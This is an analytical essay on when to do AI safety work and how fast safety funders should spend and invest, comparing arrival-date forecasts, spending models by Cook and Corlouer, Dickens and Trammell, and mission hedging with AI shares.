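The last effect, serial depth, applies to work whose stages cannot overlap. For example, five year-long research stages that must be done in order take five years, however many people work on them. This is a reason to start early, but Ord was least sure of this effect because the business examples he knew had lead times of a couple of years at most.

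He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct research until later. He thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much early on. He made an exception for direct research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic credibility or attracts supporters. One commenter thought this exception was large, because a group that only discusses research will attract people who enjoy discussing it instead of the researchers it would attract by doing interesting work.

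### Waiting for a date nobody knows

Ord's advice assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He inferred this from a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading researchers was 2050.

But nearsightedness depends on how far away the arrival date is, which nobody knows. To see how much this matters, suppose a unit of direct work is worth 1 if done in the five years before arrival, 0.1 if done earlier, and nothing if done afterwards.

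| Belief about arrival | Value of work done now | Value of work done in seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be in 12 years | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ord's 2026 distribution | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Kokotajlo's earlier distribution | 0.60 | 0.17 |

If the arrival date is known, waiting makes the work ten times as valuable. Under Ord's distribution, the advantage of waiting disappears, because there is a 20% chance that the technology arrives within five years and a 30% chance that it arrives before year seven. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, work done now is worth about three and a half times as much as work done later.

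The calculation assumes that people get no warning. If they could recognise the start of the last five years, they could save their direct work until then. Ord now expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, which weakens the advice he gave in 2014. His reasons for doing course setting early still hold, although a movement that needs fifteen years to grow may not have that long.

### Why late arrival means a different world

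If AI transforms the world in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president as in 2026, and the leading companies and techniques will be familiar. In his essay for Forethought, Ord contrasts this with arrival in 2035, two presidential elections later. The nine years before he wrote brought a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, and he thinks the next nine could bring as much change. By then, China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. American export controls will also have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry. The White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but it had shorter timelines in mind.

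Plans that depend on several current facts are the most likely to become outdated. Suppose each fact has a 90% chance of remaining true through any given year, independently of the others.

| Facts the plan needs | Chance that all hold after 2 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 39% |
| Three | 53% | 6% |

A plan that needs a particular company to be in the lead, a particular party to be in government and developers to be using today's training methods has a fair chance of working in 2028 and almost none in 2035. The same is true of influence that depends on knowing one official. Taylor and MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, give the example of investing in today's leading AI companies, which could crash in value or be overtaken by rivals.

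Some plans benefit from changing conditions. A strict licensing law that no legislature would pass today might become popular if AI pushed unemployment above 10%, so a draft may be worth having even if it looks hopeless now. Ord also suggests spending less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

### Sorting real activities

The table applies these ideas to activities from Ord's 2026 list and from Taylor and MacAskill, plus the policy researcher's reporting rules. The five-year delay for a book comes from Ord. The other delays and ratings are rough judgements.

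| Activity | Payoff delay | Flexibility | Dependence on today's companies, governments and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans built on existing safety techniques | Months to 2 years | Low | High: the plans fit current models and developers |
| Reporting rules for AI companies | 1 year | Medium: later governments can amend them | Medium: a ministry has to be willing |
| A doctorate | 3 to 6 years | High for general methods, low for a narrow thesis | Low to medium |
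| A book | 5 years | Low once it is in print | Varies with the subject |
| Outreach to school and university students | 3 to 10 years or more | High: students can specialise later | Low |
| Founding a research field | About 10 years | High: researchers can change questions | Low |
| Building a movement | 10 years or more | High, though its values are hard to change | Low |
| Backing candidates for junior office | 8 to 15 years | High: politicians deal with whatever comes up | Medium: parties rise and fall |
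| An AI safety field in China | About 10 years | Medium | Low for US companies, high for Chinese politics |

Most of the slow activities are also flexible, which helps because nobody can yet describe the world in which they will produce results. A trained student can work on whatever kind of AI exists in 2036. A book takes a long time to write and is fixed once published, so its author should choose a subject that will last.

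Plans built on existing techniques are urgent if transformative AI arrives early but poorly suited to a late arrival. Their value falls with every new generation of models, so a team with a good plan should offer it to developers now. An AI safety field in China, by contrast, will probably take many years to build, and Taylor and MacAskill expect it to matter more if transformative AI arrives late, because China is then more likely to be developing the most advanced AI.

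### When later tools will do the job better

A project that starts later can finish sooner if the tools improve quickly enough in the meantime. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked this out for starships. The blog Centauri Dreams describes his example, a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto's orbit. If the attainable speed doubles every h years, a ship that leaves in t years' time will arrive after

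t + τ₀ / 2^(t/h)

years, where τ₀ is the length of the voyage for a ship that leaves today. A year of waiting adds one year to the total and shortens the voyage. At first it shortens the voyage by much more than a year, and eventually by less. The best departure time is where the two effects balance:

t = (h / ln 2) × ln(τ₀ × ln 2 / h)

If speed doubles every century, this gives a best wait of 638 years and a voyage of 144. Kennedy's own figures, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes, are about 635 and 145. A ship that left today would arrive about 11,000 years later than one that left on the best date, and a ship that left after that date would also arrive later.

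If ships' speed doubles every h years, a voyage that leaves at the best date takes h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, points out that nobody should wait for faster ships if the voyage is already shorter than that. He found that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since 1804, so the threshold is about 22 years. A voyage that would take 100 years if it left today should leave in 33 years, and would arrive 55 years from now.

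The same rule applies to computing. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues assumed in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, any calculation that takes less than 26 months on today's machines should start immediately. One that takes 41 months would finish about three months sooner if its owner waited a year and then bought a faster computer.

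#### Applying the rule to AI research

An AI safety researcher made the same argument about his field at the start of 2025, in *you should delay engineering heavy research*. AI was making research code much faster to write, and he suggested assuming that coding time would halve every year. He argued that before starting a large project, a researcher should explain why it has to happen now instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

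Kennedy's formula doesn't support this as it stands. If h is one year, the threshold is about 17 months, and many research projects are shorter than that. Research also differs from space travel because a researcher can switch to a better AI model in the middle of a project, while voyagers' technology stays the same once they have left (Kennedy, 2013). A reader made this point in a comment on One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*.

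Consider a project that would take 40 months with today's tools, when better tools double the speed of work every year.

| Plan | Finishes after | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 40 months | 40 |
| Wait 14.5 months, then keep the tools of that date | 31.8 months | 17.3 |
| Start now and adopt each new tool | 20.7 months | 20.7 |
| Wait 14.5 months, then adopt each new tool | 26.5 months | 12.0 |

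A team that can change tools finishes soonest by starting now. Waiting saves 42% of the work but delays the result by about six months, which lowers its expected value by about 2% under Ord's distribution of arrival dates and 6% under Kokotajlo's. Waiting is worthwhile if the team has something useful to do in the meantime and nobody needs the result sooner.

Waiting saves less if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding makes up half of a one-year project, and the time needed for coding halves every year. In two years, the coding will take one and a half months, but the rest of the work will still take six, so the project will take seven and a half months.

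The researcher checked five papers he worked on in 2024 and concluded that about half were badly timed. One analysed a competition in which teams tried to extract secrets from AI models and defend them. The models were soon out of date, and he thought the same paper would take far less effort in 2026 and have more relevant results. Immediate publication was right for a paper on how to steal part of a commercial model, because the weakness already existed. He would also start work now if it removes an obstacle for other researchers or shows policymakers what current AI does, since ideas take time to spread.

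#### What people lose by waiting

One Useful Thing warns of a "learning trap". Its writer spent years building teaching games by hand, and AI later made much of that work unnecessary, but he could get useful games out of the AI only because he had learned how to make them. Similarly, a commenter on Centauri Dreams recalls running a calculation for a year on a $100,000 computer in 1982. Decades later, a $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. If he had waited, he would have learned nothing in 1982, and if every customer had waited, nobody would have paid for the development of faster machines.

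A small trial can be a good compromise. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies decide when to adopt AI. Expecting better AI systems makes the technology more attractive but can make full deployment today less attractive, particularly when a company could not easily replace its system later. In that case, a pilot is worthwhile if the company learns skills that carry over to the next system. A research group could likewise test a method on one small model and leave the large experiment until coding takes less work.

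Waiting also does more harm when danger is already accumulating. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. A company can pause its capability research once, for 12 months, and use the freed computing power for safety. In one version of the model, safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and early findings lose some of their value. Pausing 9.2 months in is then best, and reduces the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. An earlier pause would rely on weaker tools, and a later one would leave more of the period unprotected. The inputs are judgements, but the model shows how starting immediately and waiting for better tools can both be mistakes.

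### Research that AI may soon do itself

If AI takes over most research on a topic, human work on it now may add very little. Let A be the date when AI can do the research, d the time it will then need, and U the date when someone will use the result. If

A + d ≤ U

then people can leave the question to AI without losing anything. How nations should divide distant galaxies is a question of this kind. So, probably, is the detailed law for living alongside AI far more intelligent than humans.

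Other questions need answers before AI can supply them. Some checks on government work only because officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and people need to know which of these checks will fail once AI does those jobs. They also need to know whether weaker AI systems could already help someone make a biological weapon, and which kinds of work to automate first.

Since all three quantities are uncertain, the decision depends on how likely AI is to do the work in time. Suppose AI has a probability q of raising the total effort on a topic a hundredfold before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise adds nothing. With logarithmic returns, a hundred times the effort makes each additional unit worth a hundredth as much. Human work today therefore keeps (1 − q) + q/100 of the expected value it would have if AI added nothing.

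| Probability that AI does the work in time | Value that human work keeps | How much better the topic must otherwise be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2 times |
| 75% | 26% | 4 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |

If AI has a 50% chance of taking over a topic in time, that chance is one consideration among several, because one topic is often twice as important as another. It becomes decisive only when it is well above 90%. A community should also keep some people on topics that AI will probably take over, in case it doesn't. Those people should plan for futures in which AI help doesn't come in time, because those are the futures where their work matters.

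#### How much research AI can do now

METR's finding that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic supports a high q for some kinds of research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his model, write the simulations and edit the draft. He directed the work and checked all of it.

Judgement is harder to automate. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that can run a research project from the literature search to the finished paper. According to the paper, full automation lowers quality where knowledge of the field matters, but having a person approve every step removes the gain in speed. The system therefore has a mode in which people intervene at six points, including the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment. The paper dates from May, and AI has improved since, but benchmarks seem to overstate what it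 can do in real work, judging by Naam's data from inside OpenAI.

A q above 90% seems reasonable for an experiment that is mostly coding and whose result nobody needs until the 2030s. For advice on a law that a parliament will vote on in 2028, 50% may be too high, even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. Legislators need time to absorb an idea, the company that owns the AI may keep it for internal use, and the AI may be much better at engineering than at political judgement.

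Some human research becomes more valuable if AI will later automate research, because it affects what the AI will do. Someone who has studied a question can better recognise a good answer and show an AI what one looks like. AI may also learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones, so a clearer definition of "loss of control" today could improve thousands of later studies. Early norms may last too, so if companies settle on a careless way of treating AI systems that might have feelings, better research may come too late to change it.

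Research is also only part of preparation. AI might take an afternoon to design a network for detecting new pathogens, but governments would still have to build the laboratories and hire the staff.

### Late-scenario work that cannot wait

Some work is useful no matter when the technology arrives. Taylor and MacAskill point out that direct work on early arrival also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if arrival is late. Ord recommended general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. But these resources have no effect until someone uses them. An official who plans to spend ten years gaining influence before risking any of it will have achieved nothing if AI arrives in year nine.

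Other work helps only if the technology arrives late, but must begin now. Postponing a project with payoff delay d by one year reduces its expected value from V × S(d) to V × S(d + 1). On Ord's distribution, a project that takes between five and eleven years loses about 6.5% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's, a five-year book loses about 15%. A one-year delay is therefore acceptable if it brings much better tools or information, but several years of delay add up to a large loss.

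Delaying growth work causes a further loss. If a field grows by 21% a year, founding it a year later leaves it 17% smaller at every later date. Delay also matters for student outreach. A 17-year-old who becomes interested in AI safety in 2026 will be 26 in 2035, with a degree and several years of experience, while a 17-year-old who becomes interested in 2031 will be only 21 in 2035. A candidate for a state legislature who misses an election may have to wait two or four years for the next one, and no later tool will replace the experience she would have gained in office.

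The policy researcher can apply the same test to each part of her work. The reporting rules should come first, because the ministry is ready now and may not be after an election. If she also decides to write the book, she should begin with the steps that AI will not speed up, such as interviewing officials, finding a publisher and working out what she thinks. She can leave the literature review and most of the fact-checking until better tools can do them faster.

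## How fast should a fund spend, and what should it hold meanwhile?

A fund can put off its choice in a way that the policy researcher cannot, because the money it keeps will grow, while any working hours she does not use in 2026 are gone. But if the technology arrives before the fund spends the money, the money may be useless for its intended purpose.

Suppose investments return 7% a year. On Ord's distribution, the hazard over the next three years averages 3.5% a year, so a dollar kept for one year is worth 1.07 × 0.965 = 1.03 dollars today, and keeping it is slightly better than spending it. On Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, with a 10% chance of arrival in the first year, the kept dollar is worth 0.96 dollars, so the fund should spend it. If next year's dollar will also buy 5% less because the field is more crowded, its value on Ord's distribution drops to 0.98 dollars, and spending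 is better there too.

A whole fund cannot decide this way, because a large sum spent in one year achieves much less per dollar than a small one. Suppose a year's research output grows with the 0.3 power of the amount spent. Spending $8 million in one year then produces 1.9 times as much research as spending $1 million, while spreading the $8 million evenly over eight years produces 8 times as much. So the fund needs a schedule for what share of its capital to spend each year until the technology arrives.

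### A model of money, research and influence

The most detailed attempt to calculate an optimal spending schedule for AI safety is Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They imagine one funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence over the people developing AI, and invests the rest.

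Three stocks change over time. With the main estimates that Cook supplied, they follow these equations, in which a prime means the change per year:

money: M′ = rM − a − b

research: R′ = a^0.3 − 0.03R

influence: I′ = b^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I

Money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The high starting figure includes new donors as well as investment returns. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, a half-life of about 23 years. Influence has a half-life of less than three years, because the companies that listen to the funder may fall behind others. The factor I^0.3 means that a funder who is already trusted gains more influence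 per dollar. But competition lowers c(t), the influence that a dollar buys. Cook guessed that in 2022 it was 60% of its 2015 level and that it would eventually fall to 2%.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, Z:

Z = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, enough research can fully make up for a lack of influence. If ρ is very negative, the result is limited by whichever is scarcer. Cook set ρ to 0.3, on the view that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

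The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(Z − Z₀)))

Z₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l sets how steep the curve is there. The funder then maximises

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. In words, the funder multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance of being ready for it that year, and adds up the products. The discount rate d, set at 2%, allows for other catastrophes and for anything else that might make the work irrelevant.

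Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a whole path instead of a single number, gives the conditions for the best schedule. At every moment, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar left invested must add the same amount to the objective. This is the equal-marginal-value rule applied across years. Cook and Corlouer solved the equations numerically, but they warn that the solver does not always find the best schedule.

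### What the model recommends

The two researchers ran nine cases, combining three median arrival dates with three levels of difficulty. The first figure in each cell is the share of capital the funder should spend per year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much higher the objective is than if the funder spent a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
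|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and other passages of the article give figures for the hard cases that differ by a few percentage points. The authors estimated that actual spending on AI risk was at most 3% a year at the time, so every cell in the table implied that funders should spend faster. The best schedule usually does 5% to 15% better than spending only the returns and keeping the capital constant.

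Difficulty has opposite effects in the first and last columns because the curve is S-shaped. In the easy case, the chance of success if AGI arrived at once is 25%, and the funder needs about 5.5 more units of preparedness to raise it to 50%. The medium case starts at 10% and needs 22 units, and the hard case starts at 4% and needs 64. The curve is steepest near even odds, so a funder facing a hard problem gains little until preparedness has risen a long way. If the median arrival date is 2030, the funder has no time to let the money grow first and has to spend heavily now and hope that is enough. If it is 2050, the funder can save for two decades and then buy enough work to reach the steep part of the curve.

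Money has sharply diminishing returns in the model. With the assumed $4 billion, the objective (roughly the chance of success) is 0.32. Ten times as much money raises it to 0.67, and a tenth as much lowers it to 0.09.

#### A warning before arrival

In another version, the funder learns from a "fire alarm" exactly when AGI will come. If the alarm sounds six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of the remaining money in that time, the objective is 36% higher than with no alarm, which would raise it from 0.32 to about 0.43. If it sounds a year ahead and the funder can spend 20%, the objective is 56% higher, which would raise it to about 0.49.

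Cook and Corlouer found, somewhat to their surprise, that a funder who will get a warning does best by spending more before it comes. This may be because they assume that last-minute money achieves little. Doubling it adds only 3.5% to new research and 7% to new influence, while doubling the research or influence the funder already has makes the last-minute effort 23% more productive. On these assumptions, it is better to reach the final six months with trained people and trusted contacts than with a large bank balance.

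The gains also depend on an alarm that is never wrong and gives the exact date. Ord doesn't expect a warning that clear, and a funder who is only half convinced would hesitate to spend the reserve.

#### When it pays to bet on one date

In most cases, the model does not support saving for a late arrival when a funder expects an early one but thinks nothing can be done in time for it. The model supports this only when the present chance of success is very low but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. In the paper's example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success would be only 0.1% if the technology arrived immediately.

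The opposite strategy, spending heavily now despite expecting the technology to arrive late, makes sense when research cannot replace influence and influence is about to become much more expensive or wears off quickly. The authors wanted more work on this second case because the opportunity will not last.

#### How much weight the results can bear

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, he let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for the spending schedule that did best on average. The best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Part of the drop comes from holding the rate fixed for many years, since a fund that spent 30% every year would soon be nearly empty. But the result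 also shows that the figures of 25% to 35% apply only to someone confident in one particular set of inputs. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

The authors think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of outside research. Universities and companies also work on safety, and if they do enough of it, the funder's schedule hardly matters. In the model, the funder also cannot delay AGI, and AI does not make research cheaper as it improves, although a user can roughly imitate the latter effect. Returns to spending stay the same over time, whereas real grantmakers are often short of good projects and can spend now to create more. The model also assigns no value to money left when AGI arrives.

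The table's dates also need updating, since a median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022. Ord's present median is twelve years away, which falls between the first and second columns, and Kokotajlo's was already closer than any in the table. The model also fits arrival dates to a smooth curve that starts from zero, so it gives the next few years almost no probability. That was a mild assumption in 2022 but would be a serious error now.

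The largest change came within weeks, when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. He held $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that the authors attributed to effective altruists. If the money for AI risk had shrunk in proportion, it would have fallen by about half. In the model, halving a funder's money lowers the objective from 0.32 to 0.22, which is a larger difference than any choice of spending rate in the table makes.

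### Why other models spend less

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, built a simpler model in which spending never goes above about 5% a year. Donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know how much research is needed or when AGI will arrive, and estimates of both could be off by a factor of ten. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can spend the remaining money on other good things, but otherwise everyone dies.

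| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | About 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines also lead to faster spending in Dickens's model, but the spending rates are far lower than in Cook and Corlouer's. Much of the difference probably comes from how the models value leftover money. Dickens's donors value it in proportion to its logarithm, so they weigh each dollar spent on safety against what it could buy in a transformed world. In an earlier draft he gave leftover money no value, as Cook and Corlouer do, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. He changed this because if money has only one use in a model, the best choice will obviously be to spend it on that use.

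His donors can also buy any amount of research instantly, so they don't need to spend years building up a field, which removes one reason to start early.

Dickens later applied the model to labour. He assumed that the field has 1% of the labour it needs, that effort spent on recruiting and training grows by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date is 2050. The best plan was then to do only recruiting and training until 2050. This is a pure bet on late arrival, made for the same reason as the bets in Cook and Corlouer's model. A field with 1% of the labour it needs will probably fail if the technology comes soon, so the plan makes no provision for early arrival.

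#### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of waiting. In an interview, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he argues that a donor who invests can give more later and will know better what to give it to. He thinks these benefits outweigh the risk of losing the money or of a successor's values drifting.

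The formal version is in Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*. A lone spender with a constant discount rate δ and investment return r should spend a constant share of the remaining capital each year:

share = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here γ measures how quickly returns to a year's spending diminish. If δ equals r, the share is r whatever γ is, so the fund spends exactly its investment returns. The fund grows if δ is below r and shrinks if δ is above it. With γ = 1, which gives logarithmic returns to spending, the share is δ. A perfectly patient donor (δ = 0) with γ = 1 therefore has no best schedule, because waiting a little longer is always better.

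The hazard of arrival can take the place of δ. For a hazard that changes over time, the case γ = 1 gives a rule that is easy to use. The fund should divide its present capital between future years in proportion to S(t), and so its first year's share is

1 / (expected number of years before arrival)

| | Ord | Kokotajlo's earlier distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years before arrival | 36 | 9.5 |
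| Share to spend in the first year | 2.8% | 10.5% |
| The same with Cook and Corlouer's extra 2% discount rate | 5.4% | 13% |

The expected years depend on the assumption that the hazard in the last part of each distribution continues unchanged. Ord's figure depends heavily on very late arrivals, so an extra 2% discount nearly doubles his share, even though it hardly affects the 2030s. The rule leaves out the S-shaped curve and the rising cost of influence, but its results are similar to Dickens's under one forecast and to Cook and Corlouer's under the other.

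#### Other people's money

The models so far have one funder, or many who act together. Trammell studied two who share a cause but differ in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient one pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. The patient funder thinks the other is already spending too much early on, so it has no reason to add more. The impatient funder gains by moving first, knowing that the other will cover the later years.

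Trammell concludes that if impatient funders hold most of the money for a cause, a patient funder with a small share would give up almost its whole budget to escape a law that forces foundations to pay out a minimum each year. By 2020, American donors held nearly $150 billion in donor-advised funds, which are accounts that set money aside for later giving. On his account, this could be a sensible response to how quickly others spend, though critics have called it hoarding.

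The same should hold for two funders who are equally patient but have different timelines, because the hazard plays the same role in the problem as impatience. Someone with Kokotajlo's forecast would pay for most of the work in the next few years, while someone with Ord's would save for the 2030s. But a funder with a long view is right to hold back only if others spend more than it thinks best. If Cook and Corlouer are right that the whole field was spending too slowly, such a funder had no excess to offset.

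The arguments for patience also come mainly from causes with no deadline. Someone who gives to the very poor can compare the return on shares with the changing cost of helping one person. But Bouchard (2025) points out in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that the recipients of a cash grant could invest it themselves and earn the same return. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing extinction risk changes over time.

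| | Cook and Corlouer | Dickens | Trammell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The chance that AGI goes well | The good that leftover money does if humanity survives | A continuing benefit, such as a public service |
| Money left at arrival | Worthless | Valuable | No arrival date |
| A large sum spent at once | Achieves much less per dollar | Achieves just as much per dollar | Achieves less per dollar |
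| Other funders | Ignored | All act together | Central |
| Best spending rate | 5–35% a year this decade | Up to about 5% a year | Nothing at first, for the patient funder |

A funder choosing between these should first decide whether money will still be useful after arrival. A funder who thinks it will not, and expects arrival within about ten years, has good reason to spend more than the capital earns. Spending rates above 20% need a further argument, for example that influence over AI companies is about to become much more expensive.

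### Investments that pay if the technology comes early

A fund that keeps part of its money also has to choose what to hold. The usual advice is to diversify, because a concentrated fortune can vanish, as Bankman-Fried's did. But there is also an argument for deliberately concentrating investments.

Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, showed that a foundation can sometimes do better by owning more shares in companies that profit from the harm it fights, although many foundations refuse to own any. She called this mission hedging. For example, if smoking unexpectedly increases, tobacco shares rise just when a charity that fights lung cancer has more work to do. If smoking declines, the charity loses money on the shares but also needs less.

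Her formula compares two assets, j and k. Moving a small part of the fund from k to j changes its expected success in proportion to

Cov(u, rⱼ − rₖ) + E[u] × E[rⱼ − rₖ]

where u is the good that one more dollar does and the r's are the two returns. The second term is the ordinary difference in expected return. The first is positive when j does better than k in the same circumstances in which an extra dollar does more good. A foundation that retrains the unemployed should for this reason avoid shares that crash in a recession.

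She did not recommend the strategy to everyone, telling the American Economic Association that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations." Owning the shares may help the company, put off donors or trouble the foundation's own staff.

#### A worked example with AI

Suppose that early arrival has a probability of 0.2, and that a dollar spent before an early arrival does three times as much good as a dollar spent if arrival is late. The fund can hold one of two assets, whose value at the end of the period is a multiple of the starting value:

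| | If arrival is early | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-heavy asset | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.12 |
| The whole market | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.12 |

The two assets have the same average return, so an ordinary investor who ignores risk would not care which to hold. If the fund can spend everything in time, the AI-heavy asset is worth 0.2 × 3 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.92 and the market is worth 0.2 × 3 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.60, so holding the AI-heavy asset as a hedge does 20% more good.

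But money from an early arrival is useful only if the fund can spend it well before the technology changes everything. Let s be the share of that money the fund can spend well in time, and suppose the rest is wasted. The AI-heavy asset is then worth 1.2s + 0.72 and the market 0.72s + 0.88, so the AI-heavy asset is better only if s is above one third.

| Share well spent before an early arrival | AI-heavy asset | Market |
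|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| One third | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Half | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| All | 1.92 | 1.60 |

The threshold is one third because money does three times as much good when arrival is early, so the advantage disappears if only a third of the money can be used. Roth Tran's model avoids this problem because the foundation sees how bad things are and then spends its whole endowment on them. A charity that finds more smokers than it expected can still run a campaign, but a fund whose shares double in the month that AI escapes human control cannot do much with the gain.

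The value of s depends on when the shares rise. In their version with a six-month alarm, Cook and Corlouer assumed a funder could spend 10% of the money in time, with a plausible range from 1% to 50%. If AI shares rise only in the last few months, the hedge therefore probably does harm. If they rise over several years, as investors watch AI companies' sales grow, the fund can sell some each year and make grants that have time to work. A rule to sell a fixed part after every large rise would raise s. The fund may be unable to sell shares in a private company until it lists on a stock exchange.

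The threshold moves a good deal with the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Share the fund must be able to spend well |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The AI-heavy asset returns 0.85 if arrival is not early | 42% |
| The AI-heavy asset returns only 1.6 if arrival is early | 67% |
| Money does only 1.5 times as much good if arrival is early | 67% |
| Early arrival has a probability of 0.1 | 75% |
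| Early arrival has a probability of 0.55, as on Kokotajlo's earlier distribution | 7% |

The last row combines a hedge with a bet that other investors are wrong. Someone who gives early arrival a probability of 0.55 expects an average return of 1.5 from the AI-heavy asset and 1.16 from the market, so she would buy the AI-heavy asset even if she cared only about making money.

#### The price of the hedge

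Other investors also want protection against AI, and their demand may already have raised the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear an AI "singularity" that suddenly makes the economy richer but most people poorer. In its main case, total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so she consumes 25% less. The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies rise by a fifth. Because AI shares pay the most when she is worst off, she will accept a lower return on them in normal times.

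In the model, if the singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. So $100 of AI shares pays $3.80 a year, while $100 of other shares pays $7.50. The difference works like an insurance premium. After ten years with no singularity, an investor who held AI shares and reinvested the dividends would have about 30% less than one who did the same with other shares. A fund that buys AI shares as a hedge pays the same premium, which amounts to lowering the 0.9 in the worked example.

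AI shares are only a partial hedge. The private stakes of founders and early investors would protect people better, but the public cannot buy them. The possibility of extinction weakens the hedge further, because shares would then pay no one. If a fifth of singularities end in extinction, the price of AI shares drops to 20.5 times their dividend.

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything in the paper after the preface, where he reports that one proposition, which does not concern prices, is incorrect as written. A bigger problem for a fund that takes early arrival seriously is that, with Chen's other inputs and no extinction risk, the model has no finite price for AI shares once the yearly chance exceeds about 2.8%. Ord's yearly chance starts at 3.5%, so the model shows how a premium can arise but cannot measure it for someone with Ord's forecast.

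#### Donors who are already exposed

Many funders of AI safety work already have large investments in AI. Some have stakes in Anthropic. Good Ventures, one of the largest donors, still appears to hold shares in Meta. Some funders hold these investments deliberately as a hedge. The field as a whole will have plenty of money if AI succeeds soon but will be short of it if AI shares crash, probably at a time when other shares are falling too.

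This weakens the argument for anyone else to do the same. Suppose every other donor holds the AI-heavy asset and returns to total funding are logarithmic. The field will then have 2.0/0.9, or 2.2 times, as much money if arrival is early. If an extra dollar did three times as much good in that case with equal funding, it now does only 1.35 times as much, and the share that a new donor must be able to spend in time rises from 33% to 74%. A small fund would often help more by holding something else, so that money is still available for the work in the years after a crash.

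#### Could bonds do better?

Interest rates might also respond to early arrival. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates after inflation would be high, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against that wealth now, and people who expect to die have little reason to save. In a standard simple model, the interest rate is

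impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ now measures how quickly people tire of extra consumption. With impatience of 1%, γ = 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 11%, it is 12%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it is 8%.

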